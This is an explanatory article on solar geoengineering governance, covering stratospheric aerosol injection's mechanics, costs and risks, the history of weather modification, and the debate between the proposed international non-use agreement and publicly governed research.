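# Solar geoengineering governance and the problem of unilateral deployment

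## Stratospheric aerosol injection and how it became a serious proposal

Solar geoengineering, which official bodies call solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. By far the most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release particles, or a gas that forms particles, into the stratosphere. The stratosphere is the dry, stable layer of air that begins roughly 8 km up near the poles and closer to 20 km up in the tropics. The main alternative, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low ocean clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. Nobody has yet done either on a scale that would change the global climate.

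Interest has grown because emissions have not fallen as governments promised. The Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025) puts average warming in 2015–2024 at about 1.24°C above pre-industrial levels and cites a United Nations estimate that current policies lead to a peak of about 3.1°C this century. SAI could offset some of that warming within a few years. A large state could pay the direct cost alone and begin without anyone else's consent, though the effects would be felt worldwide.

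### How it works

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, and SAI would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more. Greenhouse gases warm it by slowing the escape of heat. The two effects can cancel in the global average temperature without cancelling in every region or every aspect of the climate, and many of SAI's side effects come from that mismatch.

In the best-studied version, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide at an altitude of about 20 km in the tropics or subtropics. Over the following weeks, the gas would react with hydroxyl radicals to form sulfuric acid, which condenses into tiny droplets called sulfate aerosol. Droplets of the right size scatter sunlight well, sending some of it back to space. Winds would spread the aerosol around the hemisphere within a few months, but little would cross the equator unless the aircraft released the gas near it. Many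 early simulations modeled injection at the equator, where the aerosol lasts longest. The most recent set models injection at 30° north and 30° south because the cooling is more even.

The droplets stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, whereas rain washes similar particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere is attractive because this longer lifetime lets a small mass of droplets produce a lot of cooling. But carbon dioxide lasts much longer. According to the Royal Society, about 40% of any pulse of the gas leaves the atmosphere within 20 years, and about 20% is still there after a thousand. Aircraft would therefore have to replace the droplets year after year to keep offsetting the warming it causes.

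Doubling the sulfur does not double the cooling. Droplets collide and merge, and the larger ones scatter less light for their weight and fall out sooner, so each added tonne cools less than the one before. The Royal Society expects this loss to matter mainly above 10–20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. The amount of cooling from a given mass is also uncertain. Climate scientists measure radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times exerts a forcing of about 2.3. In five climate models run with the same 20 million tonnes a year, the forcing ranged from −0.8 to −2.

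### Pinatubo

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 was a natural version of stratospheric aerosol injection. Estimates of the sulfur dioxide it put into the stratosphere range from about 10 to 18 million tonnes. The Royal Society gives a peak global cooling of 0.3–0.5°C by the middle of 1992, and *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin 2026), written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives 0.2–0.6°C. Some spread is to be expected because ordinary year-to-year variation in temperature is large enough to obscure a signal of this size. Satellites recorded the haze much more clearly, and it was gone within a few years.

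So the basic chain holds in the real atmosphere. Gas forms droplets, the droplets dim the sunlight, and the surface cools. Some of the side effects also appeared. The aerosol absorbed infrared radiation and warmed the stratosphere around it, and rainfall over land and river flow both declined.

But Pinatubo has serious limits as a test of SAI. An eruption is a single pulse, and the oceans barely have time to respond before it fades. Under a sustained forcing, only about half of the eventual temperature change arrives in the first ten years. A Pinatubo every year would therefore cool the planet more than Pinatubo did, and in a different pattern, because land reacts to a short pulse much faster than sea. However, fresh sulfur added to an existing haze makes the droplets grow, so each tonne reflects less sunlight, which would reduce the cooling. An eruption that fades in a few years also gives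 little or no information about how decades of injection would affect slow patterns such as El Niño. Scientists depend on climate models to study these effects, and use Pinatubo mainly to check the models.

### What 1°C of cooling would take

Multi-model studies estimate that 1°C of cooling would require 8–16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly equivalent to one Pinatubo eruption annually. *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, a 2024 article by Josh Horton and Pete Irvine for the solar geoengineering information site SRM360, uses 12 million tonnes. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) allows a wider range of one to ten million tonnes of sulfur, or two to twenty million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, since sulfur is half the gas's weight.

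Sulfur is cheap, but lifting it high enough is difficult. Most aircraft cannot fly above about 13 km. Engineers have looked at balloons, hoses and rockets, and have mostly settled on a new tanker aircraft that would fly at about 20 km. Going higher would give more cooling per tonne, but Physics World reports an engineering comparison in which lifting material to 25 km cost at least three times as much, which outweighed the extra cooling. The Royal Society estimates that 1°C of cooling from 20 km would take about 1,800 take-offs a day, with each aircraft carrying 15 tonnes. London's Heathrow airport has about 650 take-offs a day.

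Most recent estimates put the direct cost of that degree of cooling at a few tens of billions of dollars a year. They rely heavily on the work of one analyst, Wake Smith, whose *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) covers three successive generations of tanker aircraft. Smith found that the cost per tonne hardly changes between scenarios, while the total varies tenfold depending on emissions and the temperature target.

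Much lower figures also circulate, but they usually describe a much smaller programme. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, estimated an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year. That covers only the early build-up, in which the fleet grows from eight aircraft to just under a hundred, according to Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs*. At Smith and Wagner's price of about $1,500 a tonne, it would pay for lifting some 1.5 million tonnes in an average year, between a tenth and a fifth of the amount needed to offset 1°C of warming. Anyone who quotes "a couple of billion dollars" as the price of stopping global warming has mistaken the cost of the early build-up for the cost of the full programme.

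The newest aircraft design suggests that deployment could start sooner. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* (2026) describes the IR-1, an unmanned aircraft that the small aerospace company Iris Aero has sketched around an engine already on the market. John Langford, the company's founder, believes that it could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million, and reach mass production with another three years and $1 billion. A fleet of 267, flying twice a day on 250 days of the year, would lift one million tonnes of material annually. The aircraft would cost $5.34 billion to buy and about $930 million a year to fly, excluding airbases, sulfur and insurance. Cooling the planet by roughly 1°C would take ten times as much material, which would require nearly 2,700 aircraft costing more than $50 billion to buy. David Keith, a physicist at the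 University of Chicago who has worked on the subject for decades, thinks that a modest programme could begin within a couple of years, while a large one "could easily take a couple decades to start".

Existing jets offer a cruder option near the poles, where the stratosphere is low enough for them to reach. Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds* reports a simulation in which releasing 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide at 13 km and 60° latitude each spring and summer produced about 0.6°C of cooling. Per tonne, this was only about 35% as effective as a high-altitude release in the subtropics.

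All these figures are engineers' estimates for machines that mostly do not exist. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection*, an older review, warned that such estimates tend to be optimistic. It found that a forcing of 2 watts per square metre, enough for somewhat more than 1°C of cooling in the long run, could cost up to $100 billion a year. The largest economies could afford even that, but the figure excludes any harm the cooling might do, which is what most of the argument is about.

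### What it leaves alone and what it may change

SAI reflects sunlight but does not remove carbon dioxide. The gas keeps accumulating for as long as people emit it, and it keeps dissolving into the sea and making the water more acidic.

Even so, the Royal Society expects a well-coordinated deployment to reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall, on average, compared with letting warming continue. That judgement depends heavily on coordination, which means injecting aerosols in both hemispheres, guided by science, for decades or longer and with wide international agreement. A single state acting in its own interest might deploy quite differently.

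Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) cannot restore both average temperature and average rainfall at once. Sunlight at the surface drives the evaporation that supplies rainfall. A reflective haze dims that sunlight directly, whereas greenhouse gases act mostly on outgoing heat, so cooling the planet with aerosol reduces global rainfall by more than the same cooling achieved through lower greenhouse gas concentrations. Where the rain falls matters more to most people than the global total, and that depends heavily on where the aerosol is injected. Simulations with injection only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, show large changes in tropical rainfall.

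Regional forecasts would be uncertain even for a careful deployment. Lazard (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Planetary Power*, notes that climate models disagree on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall. Some of the uncertainty comes from model errors unrelated to SAI. Many models have long produced an Asian summer monsoon, on which billions of people depend, that is too weak and stops too far south. The aerosol adds further uncertainty because it would heat the lower stratosphere in the tropics. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in regional temperature and rainfall among the possible consequences of that heating.

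The other worry is the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. The stratosphere still holds chlorine from old refrigerants and propellants, most of it in harmless compounds. According to the research organisation Reflective, reactions on the surface of sulfate droplets convert this chlorine to its active, ozone-destroying form and reduce the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise return it to harmless compounds. In simulations reported in the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 ozone assessment, enough SAI for half a degree of cooling returned springtime Antarctic ozone to about 1990s levels after twenty years, which could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by 25 to 50 years. A later start would do less damage, because the chlorine is slowly disappearing. In the tropics the effect looks small. Bednarz, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared three models there in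 *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection*, and the models differed even on whether ozone would increase or decrease.

### Termination shock

If a programme that had been masking 1°C of warming stopped, the haze would clear within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases would remain and the climate would move towards the temperature it would have reached without the programme. This rapid warming is called termination shock. At least half of the masked warming would return in the first decade, which here means half a degree or more, over twice the present rate. The Royal Society estimates that suddenly ending as little as 0.4°C of masking would produce faster warming than any seen in recent decades. The speed causes the harm, because species and farming systems that might adapt to a slow change could fail under a quick one.

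The severity of a sudden stop depends on how much warming SAI has been masking, and therefore on emissions during the programme. If governments keep emitting and inject more sulfur every year to hold the temperature steady, the masked warming grows, and so does the rebound if injections stop. The rebound would be smaller, and would eventually disappear, if they used SAI only to limit a temporary overshoot while cutting emissions to zero. An interruption of a few months, or even a year, would probably not cause a strong shock if injections resumed, and a gradual phase-out would avoid one. Experts disagree about how likely a sudden and lasting stop is.

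Whoever starts SAI on a large scale commits other people, including some not yet born, either to continue it or to phase it out carefully. Nobody could know at the outset how long that commitment would last, but the Royal Society speaks of many decades or even centuries.

### From rainmaking to Crutzen's essay

People tried to control the weather well before they worried about global warming. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, found that dry ice turned a supercooled cloud in a freezer into ice crystals. That November he scattered dry ice from an aeroplane into a cloud over Massachusetts, and snow fell from it. His colleague Bernard Vonnegut soon showed that silver iodide worked too, and the armed forces eagerly took up cloud seeding. In October 1947 a military project dropped dry ice into an Atlantic hurricane, which then turned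 and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia. Nobody could prove at the time whether the seeding had caused the turn, and many people in Georgia blamed the project. Meteorologists later concluded that the hurricane had probably begun to turn before it was seeded.

The American military remained interested, and between 1967 and 1972 it secretly seeded monsoon clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to lengthen the rains and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. Journalists exposed the operation, and the outcry helped bring about the 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification. Cloud seeding is meant to change local rain over hours or days, whereas SAI is meant to change the temperature of the whole planet. This history still matters for SAI because it is partly why governments came to regard deliberate changes to the atmosphere as a possible weapon.

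In 1965 *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could alter the climate. It suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans, for about $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed that aircraft burn sulfur in the stratosphere to imitate a volcanic haze. Engineers today are estimating the cost of broadly the same scheme.

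Over the next thirty years or so, a few scientists and one or two official reports discussed the idea, but most climate researchers avoided it, fearing that talk of a cheap remedy would weaken the case for cutting emissions. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) calls this avoidance a taboo and counts only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006.

In August 2006, Paul Crutzen published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* titled "Albedo enhancement by stratospheric sulfur injections: a contribution to resolve a policy dilemma?" Albedo is reflectivity. Crutzen was hard to dismiss because he had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how the ozone layer breaks down. The dilemma was that sulfur pollution from power stations and ships kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but it also reflects sunlight. Governments were right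 to clean it up, but doing so would expose warming that the sulfur had been masking. Because aerosol stays in the stratosphere for a long time, Crutzen calculated that putting one or two million tonnes of sulfur there each year could replace the cooling from the roughly 55 million tonnes that people were releasing near the ground, with far less harm to people's lungs. He put the cost at $25–50 billion a year.

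He recommended research rather than deployment, so that the option would exist if warming became dangerous. He wrote that deep cuts in emissions would be much better, but he no longer expected them.

The dilemma has turned out to be real. The Royal Society estimates that aerosols from human activity currently offset about a quarter of greenhouse warming. In 2020 new shipping rules cut the permitted sulfur in marine fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and most modelling studies find that the cleaner air has added about 0.03–0.08°C of warming over a decade, though scientists still dispute the figure.

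By 2009, more than 50 papers on the subject were appearing each year, according to AI Impacts. It is hard to say how much of that was due to Crutzen, since emissions were also climbing fast and other scientists were losing patience too. But the subject had become respectable. In 2011, modelling groups in several countries set up a joint project to run the same SRM simulations and compare the results. Poulin reports that the project had produced 170 peer-reviewed publications by early 2026.

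This work has not settled whether anyone should use SAI. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could use it responsibly or should rule it out. People have responded to this uncertainty in four ways. Some want governments to agree never to use SAI. Others want research to go ahead under public rules, with no decision yet on use. A third group wants states to prepare to deploy it, and a fourth would let private actors develop the technology.

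## The case for an international non-use agreement

The best-known proposal to rule out solar geoengineering came in January 2022, when Biermann, Oomen and colleagues published *Solar geoengineering*. The paper asked governments to sign an International Non-Use Agreement, committing them not to develop or deploy the technology. The sixteen authors, most of them academics who study environmental politics and law, were alarmed that experts in a few rich countries had begun to treat cooling the planet as a normal policy option. In March 2021, for instance, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had recommended a national research programme.

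### Why they think nobody could govern it fairly

Biermann and his co-authors consider the risks poorly understood, including those to regional weather, farming, and food and water supplies. Most simulations assume an orderly deployment by cooperating governments, which they think today's international politics makes impossible. They also doubt that research could ever resolve the uncertainty. Experts disagree on whether anyone could fully understand the effects before deployment, or prove afterwards that it caused a particular harm. Without that proof, a country that lost its harvest would struggle to claim compensation.

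Biermann and colleagues' main argument is about who would control solar geoengineering. Somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to release the aerosol, for how long, and who should pay for any damage. Every country would live with the results, so a fair system would have to give every country a share in the decision. Consulting the poorest countries would not be enough, because they are the most exposed to a mistake. Biermann and colleagues want those countries to hold a collective veto, but see little sign that the states able to build the technology would accept one.

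The paper then considers which existing institution could govern deployment. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, but its resolutions are not binding, and the United States or Russia would be unlikely to accept that voting rule for decisions about the planet's temperature. The UN Environment Programme has a narrow mandate, and the UN climate convention cannot enforce decisions. The Security Council can, but its five permanent members hold vetoes, so it could never act against the United States, China or Russia. The paper concludes that fair deployment would require entirely new organisations with "unprecedented enforcement powers".

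The global poor would also be the first to suffer from unchecked warming, and some writers argue that rich countries therefore owe them research into cooling. Biermann and his co-authors reply that repairing one injustice by committing another does not achieve climate justice. That is a good reason to include poor countries in the decision, but it does not show that they would be worse off under a cooling programme run by others than with no programme.

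The third argument is that the prospect of cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Energy companies and oil-dependent countries could cite it as a reason to delay, just as governments were announcing net-zero targets for 2050. This is a prediction about behaviour, based largely on the energy industry's long record of obstructing climate policy.

A world too divided to govern the use of solar geoengineering might also struggle to govern its non-use, but a ban is simpler in one respect. Its members have to agree on a single amount of cooling, zero, whereas a deployment programme would need continuing agreement on amounts, locations and compensation. A ban also needs some way to deal with a state that refuses to join.

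### The five commitments

Governments that signed the agreement would promise to:

- stop their national funding agencies from supporting development of the technology, at home or through international institutions;
- ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction;
- refuse patents, including patents on supporting technology such as refitted aircraft;
- not deploy the technology if someone else develops it;
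- object when international institutions treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

General atmospheric and climate research could continue. Governments could also exempt local methods, such as making a patch of ground more reflective. The proposal leaves open whether the agreement should be a permanent ban or a temporary moratorium.

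The most prominent critic is Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a reply in the same journal, Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argued that rejecting public research and consultation in advance would deprive future policy-makers of knowledge and capability. In expert reactions collected in SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM* (2025), however, Parson suggested that a coordinated declaration against large-scale use might calm fears of reckless or unilateral action. He objects that the 2022 proposal also limits research funding and international discussion, which would stop governments from making an informed choice either way.

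Biermann and colleagues point out that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have not held back chemistry or biology. That is reassuring for basic science but less helpful to a government that wants to know what SAI would do to its own rainfall. The five commitments do not make clear whether a public grant to simulate those effects would count as climate research or as support for the technology. Legal Planet's *Should There Be a 'Non-Use' Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* describes researchers who doubt that anyone could ever justify deployment, yet fear that the agreement would in effect ban publicly funded work on the technology.

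### From an open letter to the African ministers

An open letter accompanied the paper, and HOLO's *Experts Call for a Solar Geoengineering Ban* reported that 60 experts backed it. More than 490 academics from 61 countries had signed by February 2024 (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2024). The campaign's page *This Initiative* now puts the total at over 630, so most signed in the first two years. More than 2,000 civil society organisations have also endorsed the call.

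African governments gave the campaign most of its political weight. In August 2023 the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment, which represents all 54 African states, called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use". The African states held to that position at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024, where their opposition helped defeat a Swiss proposal for an expert group. At a meeting in Nairobi in July 2025, the ministers declared their "unequivocal rejection" of SAI and other solar geoengineering and called for a non-use agreement. They also sought a resolution of the UN General Assembly, according to ETC Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns against the technology.

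However, SRM360 notes that the ministers did not endorse outright bans or any prohibition on research, funding or patents. They adopted the campaign's name for the agreement but not its list of restrictions.

Critics also question whose view the ministers were expressing. In *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (2025), Alia Hassan wrote that civil society was largely absent from the process and that the 2022 proposal had come mainly from institutions in the Global North. Hassan works for the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), which takes no position for or against deployment.

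The claim about absence is hard to accept as stated. SRM360 lists three organisations opposed to solar geoengineering that attended the Nairobi meeting, along with one that supports research in the Global South. In *Victory at AMCEN!* (2025), ETC Group reported that its campaigner was there throughout, "pushing hard". Dieto (2025) reports in *Ministerial conference outlines Africa's path for climate and environmental action* that the Stockholm Environment Institute's African centre hosted a two-day consultation with stakeholder groups before the meeting.

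A better complaint is that the influential civil society groups were mostly on one side. Parson observes that the ministers' text repeats, largely word for word, claims that a few campaign groups have made for more than 15 years. Two of those groups celebrated the result nearly two weeks before the ministers finalised it. The rejection was one of 63 resolutions in the ministers' declaration, which Parson takes as a sign that governments had not yet given the subject serious attention.

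Aarti Gupta, a professor at Wageningen University who leads the campaign with Biermann, sees African leadership instead. In *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, Gupta (2025) counts close to sixty Global South countries that have spoken out against the technology, nearly all of them African. African governments have taken the same position at three major meetings over two years, which looks more like settled policy than the work of lobbyists at one conference. Their position is weak evidence of public opinion, however. Hosea Patrick, a political scientist at McMaster University who studies African views of solar geoengineering, reports that people are generally unfamiliar with the idea and suspicious of Western motives.

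Some African campaigners distrust calls for more inclusion. In *When "Inclusion" Dilutes Justice* (2025), Mfoniso Antia Chris Xael of the Health of Mother Earth Foundation argues that deliberation without clear red lines easily turns into acquiescence, because the discussion moves from whether to develop the technology to how and when. Xael directed this criticism at DSG by name.

The UN Environment Assembly met in Nairobi in December 2025 with no solar geoengineering item on its agenda, but on the sidelines the Africa Group began a dialogue among interested states on a non-use agreement. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (Geoengineering News, 2025) cites the Center for International Environmental Law, which opposes the technology, as saying that the initiative aims to ban funding, experiments, patents and official promotion. These aims are much closer to the 2022 proposal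 than the ministers' July text was. The Guardian backed the African call in an editorial. Portia Adade Williams and Angela Churie Kallhauge replied in a letter to the newspaper that shutting down research would misrepresent African views and silence scientists.

In December 2023, the European Parliament urged the EU to initiate a non-use agreement. In April 2026, the EU's governments backed a narrower measure, a moratorium on deployment, in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026). They also called for close monitoring and said that the EU would keep discussing international governance, including the governance of research. In *From moratorium to mandate* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, welcomed the decision but warned that the moratorium should not extend to research.

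### Who opposes solar geoengineering, and why

Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to map the opposition in the journal *Climatic Change*. They read policy documents, declarations and academic statements from three groups of opponents: governments and intergovernmental bodies, civil society, and academics. They found eight recurring reasons:

- the risks and uncertainties;
- the failure to address the causes of climate change;
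- the danger of delaying emission cuts;
- likely breaches of international law;
- the entrenchment of unjust power;
- the difficulty of governing the technology;
- technological hubris;
- the violation of the Earth's integrity.

Opponents of solar geoengineering emphasize different objections. *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that governments often stress legal duties, precaution and the threat to emission cuts. Civil society groups more often talk about colonial history, structural injustice and the integrity of the Earth. Academics frequently question whether the technology can be governed and raise geopolitical risk and hubris. Opponents also borrow arguments from one another, and the language of "non-use" is spreading among them.

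Two of the study's four authors lead the non-use campaign, so they were partly studying a movement they had helped build. Their method shows which reasons organisations give in public, but not which of those reasons, if answered, would change an opponent's mind. In *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering* (2026), Gareth Davies addresses that question more directly by comparing three explanations for opposition to research: fears about safety, emission cuts or governance; confidence that emissions will fall quickly; and concern about the kind of society that solar geoengineering might create or prolong. He finds the last most plausible. If he is right, better climate models and fairer institutions would win over fewer opponents than supporters of research expect.

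### "Precaution means non-use"

In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on its main decision. The draft had acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Some people now find solar geoengineering more attractive as a way to limit this overshoot. An international group of legal, social and natural scientists argued against this approach in a Perspective in *Earth System Governance*. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their Perspective.

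Their legal argument starts from due diligence, the care that states must take to prevent serious environmental harm. That duty includes precaution, which ordinarily means restraining an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that nobody can safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering, because any programme large enough to provide it would impose those risks. They conclude that states should rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment.

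Earlier in the year, the campaign had set out the case law in *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026), which cites three advisory opinions. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea closely linked states' duty to protect the marine environment to precaution. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed the precautionary approach as a guiding principle. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. Under that standard, those who want to develop SAI would have to prove it safe and governable.

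These opinions concern states' duties over climate change, and the campaign's case for a ban on solar geoengineering is its own inference from them. Not all governments that accept the precautionary principle support a ban. The Council of the EU also called for full application of the principle, but asked only for a moratorium on deployment.

The claim about evidence is stronger, at least for the effects that matter most. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who co-wrote the Perspective, says that no small-scale test could show what the technology would do to the climate and to ecosystems. Even Pinatubo's cooling is difficult to measure, which supports his view. A trial that could detect changes in regional rainfall would have to be large and last for years. A small release could still help scientists study how droplets form and grow. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that finer detail about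 aerosols has no bearing on who would control the global temperature.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, the University of Amsterdam lawyer who led both papers, calls the need to limit the harm of overshoot "the most serious argument" on the other side. She answers that solar geoengineering would hide the warming, make it easier to keep emitting, and leave later generations dependent on it. The Perspective adds that a high overshoot is legally a failure to meet the Paris Agreement's goal, which refers to pathways with no or limited overshoot, and that artificial cooling would not repair that failure.

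But a government in that position would still have to choose between two dangers. The campaign rejects this "risk–risk" comparison. It argues that precaution does not allow states to justify experiments by weighing one speculative risk against another, and that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions. Warming is not speculative, though, and if the cuts come too late, the comparison will be hard to avoid.

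The Perspective traces the demand for more research to four misconceptions, which its authors find in a decade of major assessments and again in a working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May 2026:

- More research can solve problems that are not really gaps in knowledge. The campaign's examples include political control and redress for those harmed.
- The precautionary principle permits experiments, when it should constrain them.
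- Anyone who wants restrictions is trying to silence debate.
- Taking part in the governance of research can replace the power to decide.

Supporters of research reply that ignorance is itself a risk. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports conversations with civil society and youth representatives at the December assembly. Several worried that closing the discussion would leave the decision to more powerful actors working out of public view. Some who wanted non-use or a moratorium still wanted to keep learning. In March 2026, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental organisation, came out in favour of structured research under the title "Ignorance Is Not an Option", according to Geoengineering News's update for that month.

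The campaign's concern about participation is that a country with no say over SAI cannot stop it, even if it understands the technology. Opponents of the agreement worry that a country without its own experts may be unable to show that a deployment has harmed it, or to check a powerful state's assurance that it has not. The campaign also warns that research creates funding and careers that make deployment more likely. But if only the signatories stopped their research, it could continue elsewhere, along with the pressure to deploy and most of the expertise.

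### An agreement without the most powerful states

A non-use agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, and the countries readiest to sign are probably the least likely to deploy solar geoengineering. Cautious countries would give up the technology, but the agreement would not stop a reckless country from using it.

Biermann and colleagues argue that an agreement could work without universal membership because a broad coalition would discourage research funders, foundations and large companies. If the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries joined, they could also come close to voting majorities in international institutions and make official acceptance of solar geoengineering unlikely. The EU's April decision leaves that coalition some way off.

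*Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering* (VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a coalition might form. Civil society could lead, with science academies, research funders and campaign groups adopting their own restrictions until governments turned them into law. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines began in a similar way, with a campaign by six organisations. The United States has never ratified it, but the paper reports that pressure from supporters of a ban made American policy on landmines more restrictive.

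A region could also act by itself. Twelve African states negotiated the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa, because they thought the global treaty was too weak. It now has 27 parties, but about half the continent's countries have stayed out. Or a few like-minded countries could form a club and invite others to join. Europe's Schengen area, which removed border checks between its members, began with five states and had grown to 27 when the paper was written.

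*Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) examines treaty restrictions on weapons, ozone-depleting substances, hazardous waste and mining in Antarctica. It finds no complete model for a non-use agreement, but many elements that governments could reuse in drafting one.

These precedents show that a small group can start a rule that later spreads, but they are less reassuring about countries that never join. Every state that gives up landmines makes the world somewhat safer, whatever the others do, whereas one capable state outside a non-use agreement could cool the whole planet with SAI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which VanDeveer et al. also cite, is a closer comparison, and several countries outside it have built nuclear weapons. A non-use agreement could make deployment politically difficult for a major power but could not prevent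 it.

A non-use agreement might do more to restrain private companies. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop technology that it plans to sell to governments. Each government that signed would promise not to deploy that technology, so the company would lose a possible customer, though it might need only one.

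## The case for research under public rules

Those who want governments to fund research and put off any decision on deployment share many of the non-use campaign's worries. The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), which had alarmed Biermann and his co-authors, warns of possible damage to the ozone layer and the Indian monsoon, and puts emission cuts at the centre of climate policy. The Royal Society thinks that solar geoengineering could at best supplement those cuts. Neither body recommends using it, but both want to know more because somebody may one day have to decide about SAI, perhaps in a hurry.

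### Why study something nobody should use yet

By the time a government seriously considered SAI, it might no longer be possible to keep the planet cool without it, and the government would have to make the risk–risk comparison that the non-use campaign rejects. The Royal Society assesses many impacts this way, comparing a world with SAI to one with similar emissions and no SAI. On that basis, it expects no significant fall in global crop production. It discounts studies that found more wildfires under SAI, because their baseline was a world with deep emission cuts.

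That comparison is sensible for a government that has already missed its chance to cut emissions, but less so for one deciding today whether to fund research. If the prospect of cooling led to smaller emissions cuts, the two worlds would no longer have the same emissions, and the comparison would overstate the benefits of SAI.

Ignorance could also make a deployment far more harmful than necessary. The Royal Society describes a simulation in which aircraft released five million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, less than Pinatubo released, but only in the northern hemisphere. The tropical rain belt's northern limit retreated by about 500 km. Parts of Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Chad and Sudan lost 60–100% of their plant growth, which would probably make them uninhabitable. Simulations that balanced the releases between the hemispheres showed much smaller effects on the region's rainfall.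 A government that had not done or read this research might choose to release sulfur dioxide only in the northern hemisphere.

Scientists learned this from computer models, though, without releasing anything, so the example is a stronger argument for modelling than for outdoor experiments.

Large gaps remain even in research that could be done indoors. The Royal Society reports that researchers have not properly addressed many early concerns about ecosystems, and that there is too little work on marine life to draw conclusions. In 2021 the National Academies judged that existing studies of the effects on ecosystems, health and politics could not support an informed decision. They thought better knowledge might become urgent if the public demanded drastic climate action, or if another country deployed geoengineering without broad cooperation.

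Supporters of public research also fear that secret research would replace it. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that if researchers cannot succeed in the open, private firms or armed forces will do the work out of public view. Talati founded DSG, the deliberation group that Hassan works for. She notes that being open currently puts research organizations at a disadvantage. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds outdoor tests, has faced criticism from prominent scientists and formal requests for information, while the start-up Stardust attracted little attention until recently. Some scientists now wonder whether to be less transparent.

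There is little sign that public research crowds out private research. Stardust raised its $60 million in the same year that ARIA announced its projects. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a public programme gives governments scientists who can check a company's assurances.

The National Academies acknowledge that more research might reveal new uncertainties instead of removing old ones, and that it cannot settle disagreements over values, such as how much certainty is enough. They also warn that a research programme could give politicians an excuse to delay emission cuts, or create a community with a stake in deployment. In response, the committee proposed building governance into the research from the start.

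### What the frameworks would require

Academics led from the University of Oxford drew up the first set of rules in 2009 and sent it to a House of Commons committee. The Oxford Principles ask for five things:

- Regulators should treat geoengineering as a public good.
- The public should take part in decisions, and researchers should consult the people affected and ideally obtain their consent in advance.
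- Researchers should disclose their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones.
- A body independent of the researchers should assess the impacts.
- Governments should have rules in place before anyone deploys.

The principles do not specify who the independent body would be or whether it could refuse an experiment. They also allow companies to take part, provided regulation serves the public interest.

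In March 2010, scientists and policy experts met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. Like the Oxford Principles, their recommendations called for collective benefit, open research, repeated independent assessment and public involvement. The participants added that governments should clarify who is responsible for large experiments and who is liable for any harm.

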